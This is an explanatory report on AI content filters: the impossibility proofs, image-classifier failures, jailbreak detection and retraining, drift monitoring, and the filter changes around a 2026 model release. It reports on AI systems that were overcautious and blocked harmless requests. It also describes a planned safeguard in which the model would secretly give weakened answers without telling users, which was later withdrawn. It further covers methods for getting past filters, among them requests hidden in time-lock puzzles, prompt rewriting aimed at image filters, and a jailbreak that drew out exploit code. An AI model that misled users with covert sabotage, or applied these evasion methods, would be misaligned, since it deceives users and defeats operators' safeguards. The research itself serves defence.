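2. Pick one of each. A code can pair up texts in any way at all, so some code turns the forbidden answer into the permitted one.
3. The model could have produced the permitted answer by applying that code to the forbidden one, and the user may know how to reverse it.
4. By the rule above, the filter should have forbidden the permitted answer too.

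The same reasoning applies to every permitted answer, so the filter must either forbid everything or permit everything.

This conclusion is so extreme because the proof bans any text that could be a coded version of something forbidden. A pie recipe could in principle be an encoded weapons recipe, but hardly any are, and a real filter can go by what is likely. The user also has to tell the model which code to use, and an input filter may catch those instructions. The theorem covers only output filters. For inputs, Glukhov and colleagues rely instead on the argument from Rice's theorem, because the instructions for a code are themselves a small program.

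The assumption about the model's abilities was also optimistic in 2023. Glukhov and colleagues note that language models often make mistakes in arithmetic, though they expect models that can run code to come closer to meeting it. Cunningham and colleagues found that disguising requests and answers made even Claude Opus 4 much less accurate.

Glukhov and colleagues describe another limit, which also applies to rules about form. A user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something forbidden. Each piece is allowed, so a filter that judges one conversation at a time has nothing to block. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat misuse as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Restricting the model to a list of approved answers would be much safer but would remove most of its usefulness.

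### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

Ball and colleagues' main proof relies on the capability gap. For any source of sufficiently varied harmless prompts, they construct a model and a second source of prompts that make that model produce harmful answers. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle lets someone seal a message quickly, in such a way that opening it takes a set amount of computation. The best-known version dates from 1996. The solver starts with a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by $n$, which is the product of two secret primes. The answer is

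$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n.$$

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so sharing the work among many computers doesn't help. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. For example, with $n = 55$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the ten squarings leave remainders of 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16 after division by 55. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 times 11 can replace the exponent, 1,024, with its remainder after division by 4 × 10, which is 24. Dividing $2^{24}$ by 55 also leaves 16. The shortcut saves little with such small numbers, but with large primes it can replace billions of squarings with a few thousand steps.

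The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a request:

1. Writing a harmless prompt involves many arbitrary choices of wording, and a string of random digits could settle them.
2. The attacker uses an encrypted request in place of the random digits. Good encryption looks random, so the prompt reads like any other harmless prompt.
3. The key to the encrypted request is the answer to a time-lock puzzle, which the attacker hides in the prompt in the same way.
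4. The model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

The filter cannot distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, so if it passes 99 percent of the harmless prompts, it will also pass about 99 percent of the harmful ones.

Step 4 is the argument's weak point as a guide to real systems. Ball and colleagues designed a model that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them, and they concede that its behaviour is contrived. They proved that such a model can exist, but nobody has shown that any commercial chatbot behaves like it. The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the theorem. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from contracts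 on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. That is a fair warning, but we can't estimate from one such case how likely this weakness is to turn up.

Two companion theorems cover much more powerful filters, including ones as capable as the model. But they require the model to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key of its own. These results would matter most if someone had tampered with the model or if the model were working against its operator.

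An operator might instead have the filter reword each prompt, to destroy anything hidden in it. Ball and colleagues show that this fails too if the marks attackers hide in text can survive the rewording. They add that no one yet has a fully provable method of making such marks.

For output filters, Ball and colleagues prove that even a filter with more computing time than the model can fail. In their construction, safe and harmful answers look alike, and the filter could tell them apart only by solving a puzzle that would take it too long. An imaginary "harmfulness oracle" determines which answers are harmful, representing what happens when someone acts on them. The theorem is about answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain groups of customers. It has little bearing on a weapons recipe that a user can read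 and follow. Ball and colleagues note that output filtering is easy whenever harm is easy to recognise.

Neither paper estimates how often a deployed filter would receive requests like these, or how much work an attacker would need to find one. Attackers may rarely need anything so elaborate, because the general-purpose filters in Karne's tests missed many requests that were only worded indirectly. Ball and colleagues rule out a guarantee that an outside filter, much weaker than its model, will work for every possible model. They assume that the filter can query the model but can't inspect its internals. Activation probes do inspect the internals, so the result doesn't cover them. A model that decodes a hidden request has to do so in its own computation, where a probe might detect it.

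### Pictures unlike the training data

Image filters also fail for the simpler reason that many were trained on photographs, while generators make kinds of pictures that photographers rarely take. This difference between the data a filter was trained on and the data it now receives is called distribution shift.

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *UnsafeBench*. They searched two sources with 158 keywords for unsafe subjects and found 12,932 pictures. The real pictures came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from web pages, and the generated ones came from Lexica, a gallery of AI art made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Three of the researchers labelled the pictures by hand. Removing unclear cases left 10,146 pictures, of which 4,048 were unsafe. The unsafe pictures fell into 11 categories, including sex, violence and hate.

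Qu and colleagues tested eight classifiers. Five were conventional image classifiers, among them Stable Diffusion's own filter. The other three were general vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. The measure was the F1 score, which penalises both kinds of error:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of unsafe pictures the classifier catches, $FP$ the number of safe pictures it flags, and $FN$ the number of unsafe pictures it misses. A perfect classifier scores 1. The table gives scores for sexual content, which seven of the eight classifiers cover.

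| Classifier | Type | Real pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | conventional | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | conventional | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | conventional | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | conventional | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | vision-language | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | vision-language | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | vision-language | 0.866 | 0.827 |

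Five of the seven filters did worse on generated images than on real ones. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were trained on real images. MultiHeaded was trained on generated images and did better on them, as expected from distribution shift.

The pattern is weaker across all the categories each classifier covers, where four of the eight scored higher on generated pictures, three scored lower, and GPT-4V scored 0.71 on both. The mix of pictures may be part of the reason. About 44 percent of the generated pictures were unsafe, against 36 percent of the real ones, and F1 rises with that share even if the classifier is no better. A classifier that caught 80 percent of unsafe pictures and wrongly blocked 20 percent of safe ones would score 0.74 on the real mix and 0.78 on the generated one. Generated pictures are therefore a problem for only some filters, especially those trained on photographs.

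Qu and colleagues noticed that filters misjudged many generated pictures in an artistic style and many that combined several small images in a grid. To test whether these features caused the errors, they made painted and gridded versions of real pictures that three classifiers had judged correctly. The classifiers' accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger or the grid finer. Only 17 original pictures remained after the team discarded any whose content had changed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the errors on art may be disagreements about policy, because people differ on whether a painted nude is unsafe.

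A generator can also put familiar content in unfamiliar surroundings, which *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls a context shift. The forbidden element stays the same while harmless parts of the scene change, so a filter that catches a nude figure in an empty room may miss one in a crowd. Xie and colleagues generated 36,000 unsafe pictures with varied contexts and tested them on classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini. The classifiers missed between 4.1 and 36 percent of the nude and sexual content.

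The range of 4.1 to 36 percent appears to compare the miss rates of different classifiers on the same collection of pictures, not the effect of a change of context on one filter. The collection was meant to expose failures, so the miss rate on ordinary traffic could be much lower.

Xie and colleagues then used the failures to train a language model to rewrite new prompts, which made evasion up to six times as likely. With DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image model, the chance of getting a forbidden picture rose from zero to over 50 percent. In these attacks, the filter misclassifies pictures that come straight from the generator, with no perturbation of the pixels, so compressing or purifying the pictures would be a poor defence.

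### What better filters cost

An operator can narrow the gap by using a larger model as the filter. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, had the best overall score in most of the 11 categories. Classifying a picture with it cost about 2 cents and took about 3 seconds, so a service that made a million pictures a day would pay about $20,000 a day. Newer models may well be cheaper. GPT-4V's score ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on how Qu and colleagues worded the question, so they asked three times and took a majority vote, which cost more.

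Vision-language models also resisted small perturbations better than conventional classifiers. Under one strong attack, with changes limited to about 1 percent of the brightness range, every conventional classifier labeled at most 0.3 percent of the pictures correctly. LLaVA still labeled 71 percent of the real pictures and 59 percent of the generated ones correctly, and InstructBLIP 47 and 57 percent. Against the vision-language models, the attack had to change a written answer, which is harder than changing a single score. A better attack might well lower these figures, as happened with DiffPure.

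Making a filter larger doesn't fix every weakness. GPT-4V missed 14 percent of hateful images, compared with 31 percent for the conventional classifier Q16, but it wrongly blocked 43 percent of safe images, compared with 17 percent for Q16. The classifiers that missed sexual content in Xie and colleagues' study also included large commercial models.

Another remedy is to train filters on generated pictures. Qu and colleagues adapted LLaVA, which has about 7 billion parameters, using 80 percent of their labelled collection. Across six test collections, the resulting filter, PerspectiveVision, scored 0.79 on generated pictures, against 0.67 for GPT-4V and 0.48 for Microsoft's image filter. A far smaller filter, a set of simple classifiers on top of CLIP, scored 0.78 after training on the same pictures. This suggests that, for these pictures, the older filters lacked suitable examples more than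 computing power. The larger model's lead was wider on collections that neither had trained on, at 0.84 against 0.77.

PerspectiveVision scored 0.68 on a separate collection of unfamiliar generated pictures, compared with 0.84 on held-out pictures from UnsafeBench. Most of its generated training examples came from a single generator, so it may also do worse on pictures from the next one, and the operator would then have to retrain it. Labelling also exposes people to disturbing images. Qu and colleagues did all of it themselves to spare outside workers, and they limited viewing time, scheduled breaks and arranged mental health checks.

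A filter can also use what the generator computes while making a picture. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2025) describes such a filter for Stable Diffusion XL. A diffusion model determines much of a picture's content in its first few steps, while the picture still looks like random noise to a person. After about ten steps, Wukong takes the generator's internal features from a layer that matches words to regions of the picture. A small classifier scores those features for seven kinds of unsafe content, and the system stops generating if any score exceeds 0.5.

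On Liu and colleagues' own test set, Wukong was right 95 percent of the time, against 76 percent for OpenAI's moderation model, which received only the prompt. That put it at a disadvantage, because the same prompt can produce a safe or an unsafe picture depending on the generator's random starting point. Wukong's lead was larger on prompts that attackers had disguised, where its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.92, against 0.58 to 0.65 for OpenAI's model, but nobody had designed those prompts to evade Wukong. AI models also labelled the pictures, so the scores measure agreement with another model's judgement.

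Wukong can block a picture after about 1.9 seconds, whereas generating the whole picture and then checking it takes more than 10 seconds. Most of that saving applies only to blocked requests, because the generator still has to finish every allowed picture, and the check adds about 0.12 seconds. If one request in a thousand is forbidden, early stopping saves roughly 8 seconds per thousand requests, while the checks take about 124 seconds, though filtering the finished pictures would also take time.

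Wukong's larger drawback is that it depends on one generator. It reuses parts of Stable Diffusion XL's network, so an operator needs access to the generator's internals and has to retrain the classifier for a different model. A social platform that receives finished pictures from elsewhere can't use this method.

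## Why might a filter be updated more often than its generator, or less often?

Unlike Wukong, filters that work on text or finished pictures can stay in place when an operator switches generators. The operator can also change these filters without changing the generator. Whether operators change their filters more often than their generators depends partly on what counts as a change.

### Four kinds of update

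An "update" to a filter can mean that the operator has:

- retrained it, which changes the scores it gives;
- moved its threshold, which keeps the scores but changes which of them lead to a block;
- rewritten its rules, such as a policy that the filter reads before each verdict or a list of banned terms;
- changed what happens after a flag, for example by replacing a refusal with fallback.

Each of these can make the system stricter or more lenient. For example, replacing a refusal with a fallback gives users more than they had before, even though the filter's verdicts stay the same.

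Retraining can push one filter in opposite directions on different subjects. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen company, sells to businesses that run chatbots. The table compares the March 2026 version with later versions that the company retrained to fix particular weaknesses.

| Requests | Version | Harmful ones caught | Harmless ones blocked |
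|---|---|---|---|
| About gambling | original | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| About gambling | retrained | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Framed as role-play | original | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Framed as role-play | retrained | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The original filter let through most of the harmful gambling requests, so the company mainly needed to make it stricter on gambling. It also blocked two-thirds of the harmless role-play requests, and retraining made it far more lenient on role-play.

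### A rule for counting

A fair comparison covers one service over one period. The following rule keeps the main ambiguities apart:

1. Count one filter update each time the operator puts a change live that could alter what happens to an identical request. Changes that go live together count once.
2. Record which of the four kinds of change it was, and whether it tightened or loosened the system.
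3. Count one generator release each time the operator gives users a new named version.
4. List filter changes that arrive with a new generator separately, because the launch may have forced them.

A claim that filters are updated more often than generators means little without a rule for what counts as an update. For example, in six months an operator might release two generators, retrain the filter for one of those launches, move the filter's threshold twice, and replace refusals with a fallback once. That makes four filter updates and two generator releases. Excluding the retraining done for a launch leaves three filter updates. If only retraining counts, the filter was updated once, less often than the generator.

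Outsiders can undercount updates to both filters and generators because some updates are not announced. Systems that update themselves can be overcounted instead. *GuardrailAgent* periodically searches for new datasets and research papers to add to its three collections of material about jailbreaks, with no human involved. Counting every new entry as an update would distort the comparison, so a batch that goes live together should count as one.

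### Why filters are easier to change

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a leading language model is slow and expensive, so its refusals often lag months behind the newest jailbreaks. A filter can be hundreds of times smaller. Sangfor's filter has 1.7 billion parameters and takes about six hours to retrain on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

Retraining a filter is also less risky than retraining its generator. More refusal training changes the same network that writes code and answers chemistry questions, so the developer has to check that the network can still do those tasks well. Retraining a filter leaves the generator unchanged, though the new filter may block good answers.

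Finally, an operator can update a filter to fix one newly found failure. Filters need such fixes because they often miss attacks unlike those in their training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested Meta's LlamaGuard on three kinds of jailbreak. LlamaGuard detected 50 percent of those that placed the request in a fictional scenario, 20 percent of those that hid it in computer code, and 12 percent of those that encoded it.

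### Rapid Response

In 2024, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers stop waiting for a filter that nobody can evade and concentrate on repairing filters quickly. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, tested the idea on six jailbreak strategies. Llama Guard 2 served as the filter in front of each of three generators, GPT-4o and two small open models. The best repair method worked like this:

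1. Collect one successful example of each strategy.
2. Have a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each example, with different forbidden requests.
3. Retrain the filter on the imitations together with harmless requests.
4. Reset the threshold so that the filter blocks as many requests as before.

The last step matters because a retrained filter could catch more attacks simply by blocking more of everything. With $\tau$ as the old threshold, the operator looks for a new one, $\tau'$, such that

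$$\text{FPR}_{\text{new}}(\tau')=\text{FPR}_{\text{old}}(\tau).$$

After the filter was retrained on one example of each strategy and imitations of those examples, new attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, averaged over the three generators. Attacks that used an altered version of the strategy succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on the examples alone, about 12 percent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3 percent with the full set of imitations.

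Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the team took the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection, WildChat, which makes the result look better. The team also chose the altered strategies in advance, so nobody studied the repaired filter and designed an attack against it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew the repair method might find a way to exploit it.

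The approach also depends on noticing successful attacks quickly. Peng and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do great damage, because the repair comes only after at least one attack has succeeded. It suits defending against misuse that takes many exchanges, or against attackers who first try a technique on a trivial request.

### From the laboratory to a product

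Piet and colleagues studied how quickly a filter gets worse at catching jailbreaks if it isn't updated. They collected 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month of data. It missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later.

A jailbreak detector retrained every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels, caught 99.7 percent of jailbreaks over the whole study period, compared with 95.8 percent for a detector that was never updated. The false-positive rate was held at 0.1 percent. Weekly retraining with correct human labels did no better than retraining on the detector's own classifications.

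Those figures probably overstate how well the method would work against real attackers. Piet and colleagues simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by sampling from 76 templates according to their popularity on a website, so most of the templates in one week's traffic had already appeared, with different requests, in the previous week's training data. They also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector, and they expected self-training to fail against a completely new technique.

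Sangfor's system applies the idea to a commercial filter. Staff spend about two hours confirming a weakness and gathering at least 30 examples. Language models then write around 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and an automated check favours those the filter gets wrong or is unsure about. Most repairs took about 16 hours and some took 24, whereas staff had needed 40 to 90 hours for each by hand.

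From April to June 2026, the system fixed 14 of the company's 15 weaknesses. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the language models wrote poorly. Staff had previously fixed three or four weaknesses a month. Ming and colleagues say the pace now depends on how quickly threats appear and on the release review. This is the company's own account, and the reported hours don't include the time before anyone noticed the weakness.

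### What slows updates down

Businesses that use someone else's filter often build their own settings around its scores. Suppose a customer blocks everything that scores above 0.7, and retraining the filter lowers the scores of forbidden pictures from above 0.7 to 0.6. The customer will now let those pictures through, even if the new filter separates forbidden pictures from harmless ones better than the old one did. The supplier can reset its own threshold, as Peng and colleagues did, but it can't reset thresholds inside customers' software. It therefore has a reason to keep old versions available and to change them rarely.

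Every change also needs a new test for false positives, and measuring a low rate takes many requests. A filter with a true false-positive rate of $p$ will block about $np$ of $n$ harmless requests, give or take roughly $\sqrt{np}$. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a test on 10,000 requests gives about 10 false positives, give or take 3. An update that raised the rate to 0.15 percent would give about 15, which is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100,000 requests, the counts would be about 100 and 150, which are easy to tell apart.

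Retraining on new examples can also make a filter less accurate on old ones. To prevent this, Sangfor starts from the same base model each time and trains on everything it has kept from earlier rounds. It releases a new version only if the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, has fallen by no more than 5 points on each earlier weakness since the previous version. A filter could still lose 4 points in each of five rounds and pass every time, ending 20 points down, but that didn't happen here. The sixth version beat the original on five of six public benchmarks and nearly matched it on the other, although one intermediate version had dropped 4 points on that benchmark.

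Labelling can also slow filter updates. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes hand labelling as a major bottleneck, because moderators can't label examples as fast as slang and coded hate speech change. Language models can label faster, but a study the paper cites found that some models labelled too little material as abusive, while chat models with safety training labelled too much. An operator who retrains a filter on a chat model's labels may therefore make it stricter without meaning to.

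Attackers can also exploit automatic retraining by sending traffic meant to make the filter learn the wrong thing. This is part of the reason Sangfor keeps a person involved at the start of each retraining round.

An operator may update a filter more often if it serves several generators, because one round of retraining can protect all of them. But a mistake can also affect all of them, so the operator has more to test before each release, which may make updates less frequent.

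Developers who publish a filter for download can release a better version, but they can't recall the copies that other people are running. Under the counting rule, the new version is an update only for services that install it.

### Noticing that an update is due

Operators who update a filter only when something changes need a way to detect the change, and a poor detector can leave the filter out of date for months. *AdaptiveGuard* proposes a filter that retrains itself when it receives requests that look unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, it detected nothing unusual, so it never retrained.

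Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, show the same problem with measures of overall drift, meaning the difference between recent text and the text a filter started with. They trained a toxicity filter on older comments from Civil Comments, a public collection, and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. Their overall measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance between the frequencies of short letter sequences in the two sets. For frequencies $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, the standard definition is

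$$D=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}.$$

It runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for sets with no sequences in common.

| Measure | Change | Trigger for an update | Triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall text drift | 0.0775 | 0.30 | no |
| Share of comments attacking an identity group | +0.0325 | 0.005 | yes |
| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | +0.0123 | 0.005 | yes |
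| Average toxicity score from the filter | −0.0007 | 0.03 | no |

Attacks on identity groups rose by 3.25 percentage points, or about 211 comments in 6,500, which was too small a change for the overall measure to detect. Even if 3.25 percent of the text had been replaced with comments that shared no letter sequences with the earlier ones, and the rest had stayed the same, the distance would have been only about 0.13. About 17 percent of the text would have had to change that completely for the distance to reach 0.30.

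The team chose the triggers itself, though, and 0.30 looks too high. In a second test, the filter was tested on hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers. It missed 29 percent of the toxic comments, yet the overall measure reached only 0.28. A lower trigger would have caught both shifts, though it might also have caused many needless updates. Measuring particular harms is the better remedy, but it requires labels. The 2017 comments came with labels for identity attacks, while a live service may wait weeks for human reviewers to supply them.

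Xin, Cai and colleagues then updated the filter with 800 examples, chosen mostly because the filter got them wrong or was likely to. On Civil Comments, it caught 87.8 percent of toxic comments, up from 84.5 percent, and the reported accuracy implies that false positives stayed at about 21 percent. On the hate-speech collection, the share it caught rose from 71.1 to 85.2 percent, but false positives, inferred the same way, also rose, from about 63 to about 71 percent. The team also reset the threshold after retraining, so some of the gain on the hate-speech collection probably came from a stricter setting.

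The paper's comparison of its targeted update with an update on 800 randomly chosen examples is hard to trust. On Civil Comments, the random update reportedly caught a smaller share of toxic comments than the targeted one (85.0 against 87.8 percent) yet missed fewer in total (5.0 against 6.1 percent of all comments). These results can't both be true of the same test set, because a filter that catches a smaller share of the toxic comments must miss more of them.

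### A safety component attached to the generator

An operator who doesn't want to rely on a separate filter or retrain the generator can attach a safety component to it. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, built one for Stable Diffusion and called it SafePatch. It starts as a copy of the first half of the denoiser. At each step, the generator predicts the noise in the picture as usual, and SafePatch adds a correction:

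$$\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\text{generator}}+S_{\text{patch}}.$$

The generator stays frozen throughout. Meng and colleagues trained the component on pairs of an unsafe prompt and a safe picture that matched the rest of the prompt, so that it learned to change only the unsafe part. They also trained it on harmless pictures, which need no correction. The user gets an altered picture instead of a refusal.

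SafePatch reduced the share of unsafe results from 27 to 7 percent on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures. Stable Diffusion's own filter reduced it only to 21 percent, but that filter covers only sexual content. On the sexual prompts alone, the gap was much smaller, with 5 percent unsafe for SafePatch and 8 percent for the filter. Quality on harmless prompts hardly changed, with an FID of 24.9 against 25.2 for the unprotected generator. Automated classifiers graded the results, and one of them, NudeNet, had also helped select the training pictures, which may favour SafePatch.

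This design falls between a filter and refusal training in how it is updated. As with a filter, the operator can retrain the component without changing the generator. But each component fits only one generator. When Meng and colleagues moved to two other versions of Stable Diffusion, they trained a new component for each, and their method also uses the target generator to make the safe training pictures. Every generator release therefore requires at least one safety update, which is listed separately under the counting rule. The component also adds computation to every picture, including harmless ones.

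### The advantage of moving last

Frequent updates help most when the operator can change the filter after the attacker has committed to an attack. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied a case where one side cannot change its choice later. Fawkes and LowKey are public tools that add perturbations to people's photos before they post them. A face recogniser that a company trains on those photos is then supposed to fail to recognise the same people in ordinary pictures.

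The tools worked against a standard recogniser, which misidentified people who had used them 55 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for everyone else. But a company can run the tools too. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used them to alter photos of other people, then trained a recogniser on both the original and altered versions. This recogniser no longer misidentified the tools' users more often than everyone else.

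The company could also wait. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and by March 2021 there was a new recogniser, MagFace, that it didn't fool, although nobody had designed MagFace to resist it. An improved Fawkes didn't protect people who had used the old one, because the company already had their old photos and could learn their faces from those. Used alone, the new version could completely defeat one recogniser, but when half of a person's photos had the old perturbation and half the new, that recogniser was wrong only 6 percent of the time.

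An updated content filter can catch material that got past earlier versions, as long as the operator still has access to it. If someone gets a forbidden picture past a social platform's filter, the picture remains on the platform's servers, and the platform can check it again with every later version, so the uploader's perturbation has to fool all of them.

An attacker making a live request has the advantage. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that someone trying to evade a classifier can see which defence is in place and adapt to it. A chatbot user who gets a weapons recipe can save it, and no later update will remove that copy. An update can still stop other people from using the same technique, so its value depends on how long the technique has been working.

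If an operator updates the filter every $T$ days and attackers discover techniques at random times, a technique works for $T/2$ days on average before the next update. That is 3.5 days with weekly updates and about 45 with quarterly ones, assuming the operator notices the technique before the next update and that update stops it. If the operator takes a month to notice the technique, moving from monthly to weekly updates shortens the average only from about 45 days to 34.

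An attacker who downloads a filter can perfect an attack on their own copy and then use it on any service that still runs that version.

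## How often were the filters around Claude Fable 5 changed?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.1, 84 days later. Between the two releases, it announced that it had retrained two of the model's filters, making the cybersecurity filter stricter and the biology filter more lenient. Anthropic also changed what happens after some flags and loosened the filters again with each of the next two models.

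| Date in 2026 | Change | Kind | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 June | Open fallback replaces hidden limits on AI-development requests | after a flag | mixed |
| 1 July | Retrained cyber filter | retraining | stricter |
| By 7 August | Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, not Opus 4.8 | after a flag | more lenient |
| 7 August | New biology rules and a retrained filter | rules, retraining | more lenient |
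| 1 September | Updated cyber filter and more permitted tasks, with Fable 5.1 | rules, filter | more lenient |
| 10 November | Fewer cyber and biology blocks, with Fable 5.2 | not specified | more lenient |

### A cautious launch

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but different filters. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 handed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. It did the same with suspected distillation, which means using Claude's answers to train another model.

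Anthropic knew the filters would block many harmless requests. The biology filter blocked almost everything on the subject, because the company preferred a crude filter to delaying the model by weeks or months. The cyber filter had what Anthropic calls a safety margin, meaning that it allowed only requests that looked clearly safe and blocked many that were probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

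Some invented scores show what the margin is for. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.7, and an attacker has found a rewording that lowers any score by 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the reworded request scores 0.4 and passes. With a threshold of 0.2, the filter still blocks it. The same rewording would lower a routine bug-finding request from 0.4 to 0.1, which passes even the stricter filter, but the attacker gains little from that, and Anthropic would call it a minor jailbreak. However, the stricter filter also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5. An operator can build a similar margin by labelling borderline examples as forbidden in the training data.

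Users immediately noticed that the filters blocked harmless requests. SC Media relayed complaints from security researchers, including Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who said the model rejected tasks as innocuous as reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code set off the safeguards. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95 percent of sessions, so the filters probably hindered mostly people who worked in the blocked subjects.

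At least one of these false positives disappeared quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that on 10 June, asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" made the system switch to the weaker model. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the filter without announcing it, but one question asked twice is weak evidence, so the table omits this possible change.

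### Hidden and visible safeguards

Under one of the launch safeguards, Fable 5 was supposed to give a deliberately weakened answer, without telling the user, when it detected a request related to building leading language models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. AI researchers objected within hours, complaining mainly that users could no longer tell a poor answer from a sabotaged one.

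Late on 10 June, Anthropic backed down and promised that flagged requests would fall back openly to Opus 4.8, like those on cybersecurity and biology, and that software calling the model would receive a reason for the refusal. The changelog in the Fable 5 *System Card* (2026), the safety report Anthropic published with the model, records a revised description of these safeguards on 11 June.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguards: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust." With a visible fallback, attackers can see each time the filter catches them and keep rewording their requests until one gets through. Anthropic said that hidden safeguards could be aimed more narrowly, with very few false positives, so they were quicker to release. Making them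 visible meant accepting more false positives, and a spokesperson warned Fortune's readers to expect some.

The argument about probing is sound but limited, since an attacker could still compare Fable 5's answers with another model's and notice the weak ones. People outside Anthropic would also have found it hard to check the claim of very few false positives, because users couldn't tell when they had been given a weakened answer by mistake. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

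This change is hard to classify as a tightening or a loosening. Flagged users now get an honest answer from a weaker model, but more users may be flagged.

### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

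The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic played down the finding, saying the researchers had only got into the safety margin. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

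Anthropic trained a new cyber filter anyway, and Fable 5 returned with it on 1 July. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also flags harmless coding and debugging work more often than the old one did, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the model too restrictive.

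The 99 percent figure applies to one technique, and the filters may do much worse against altered versions of it. In Peng and colleagues' rapid-response experiments, retrained filters did much better against the attacks they had been retrained to stop than against altered versions of those attacks.

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, much longer than the 16 hours Sangfor needed for most repairs. But Anthropic was also reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon during that time, and nobody could use the technique on Fable 5 while it was offline. An operator that keeps its service running during a repair doesn't have that protection.

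The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards as they were before and after the retraining. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary includes no test method, success rate or false-positive rate. Because the same description covers both versions, it also gives little idea of what the retraining added.

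### Which jailbreaks call for a new filter?

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), published on a trade site on 3 July, covered a post that mainly explained how the existing cyber filter was meant to work. The post therefore doesn't count as an update, though the headline could be read as reporting another tightening.

In that post, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four groups:

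- **Prohibited uses**, such as ransomware, which the filter should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), which it should block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests, but the safety margin still blocked a large fraction.
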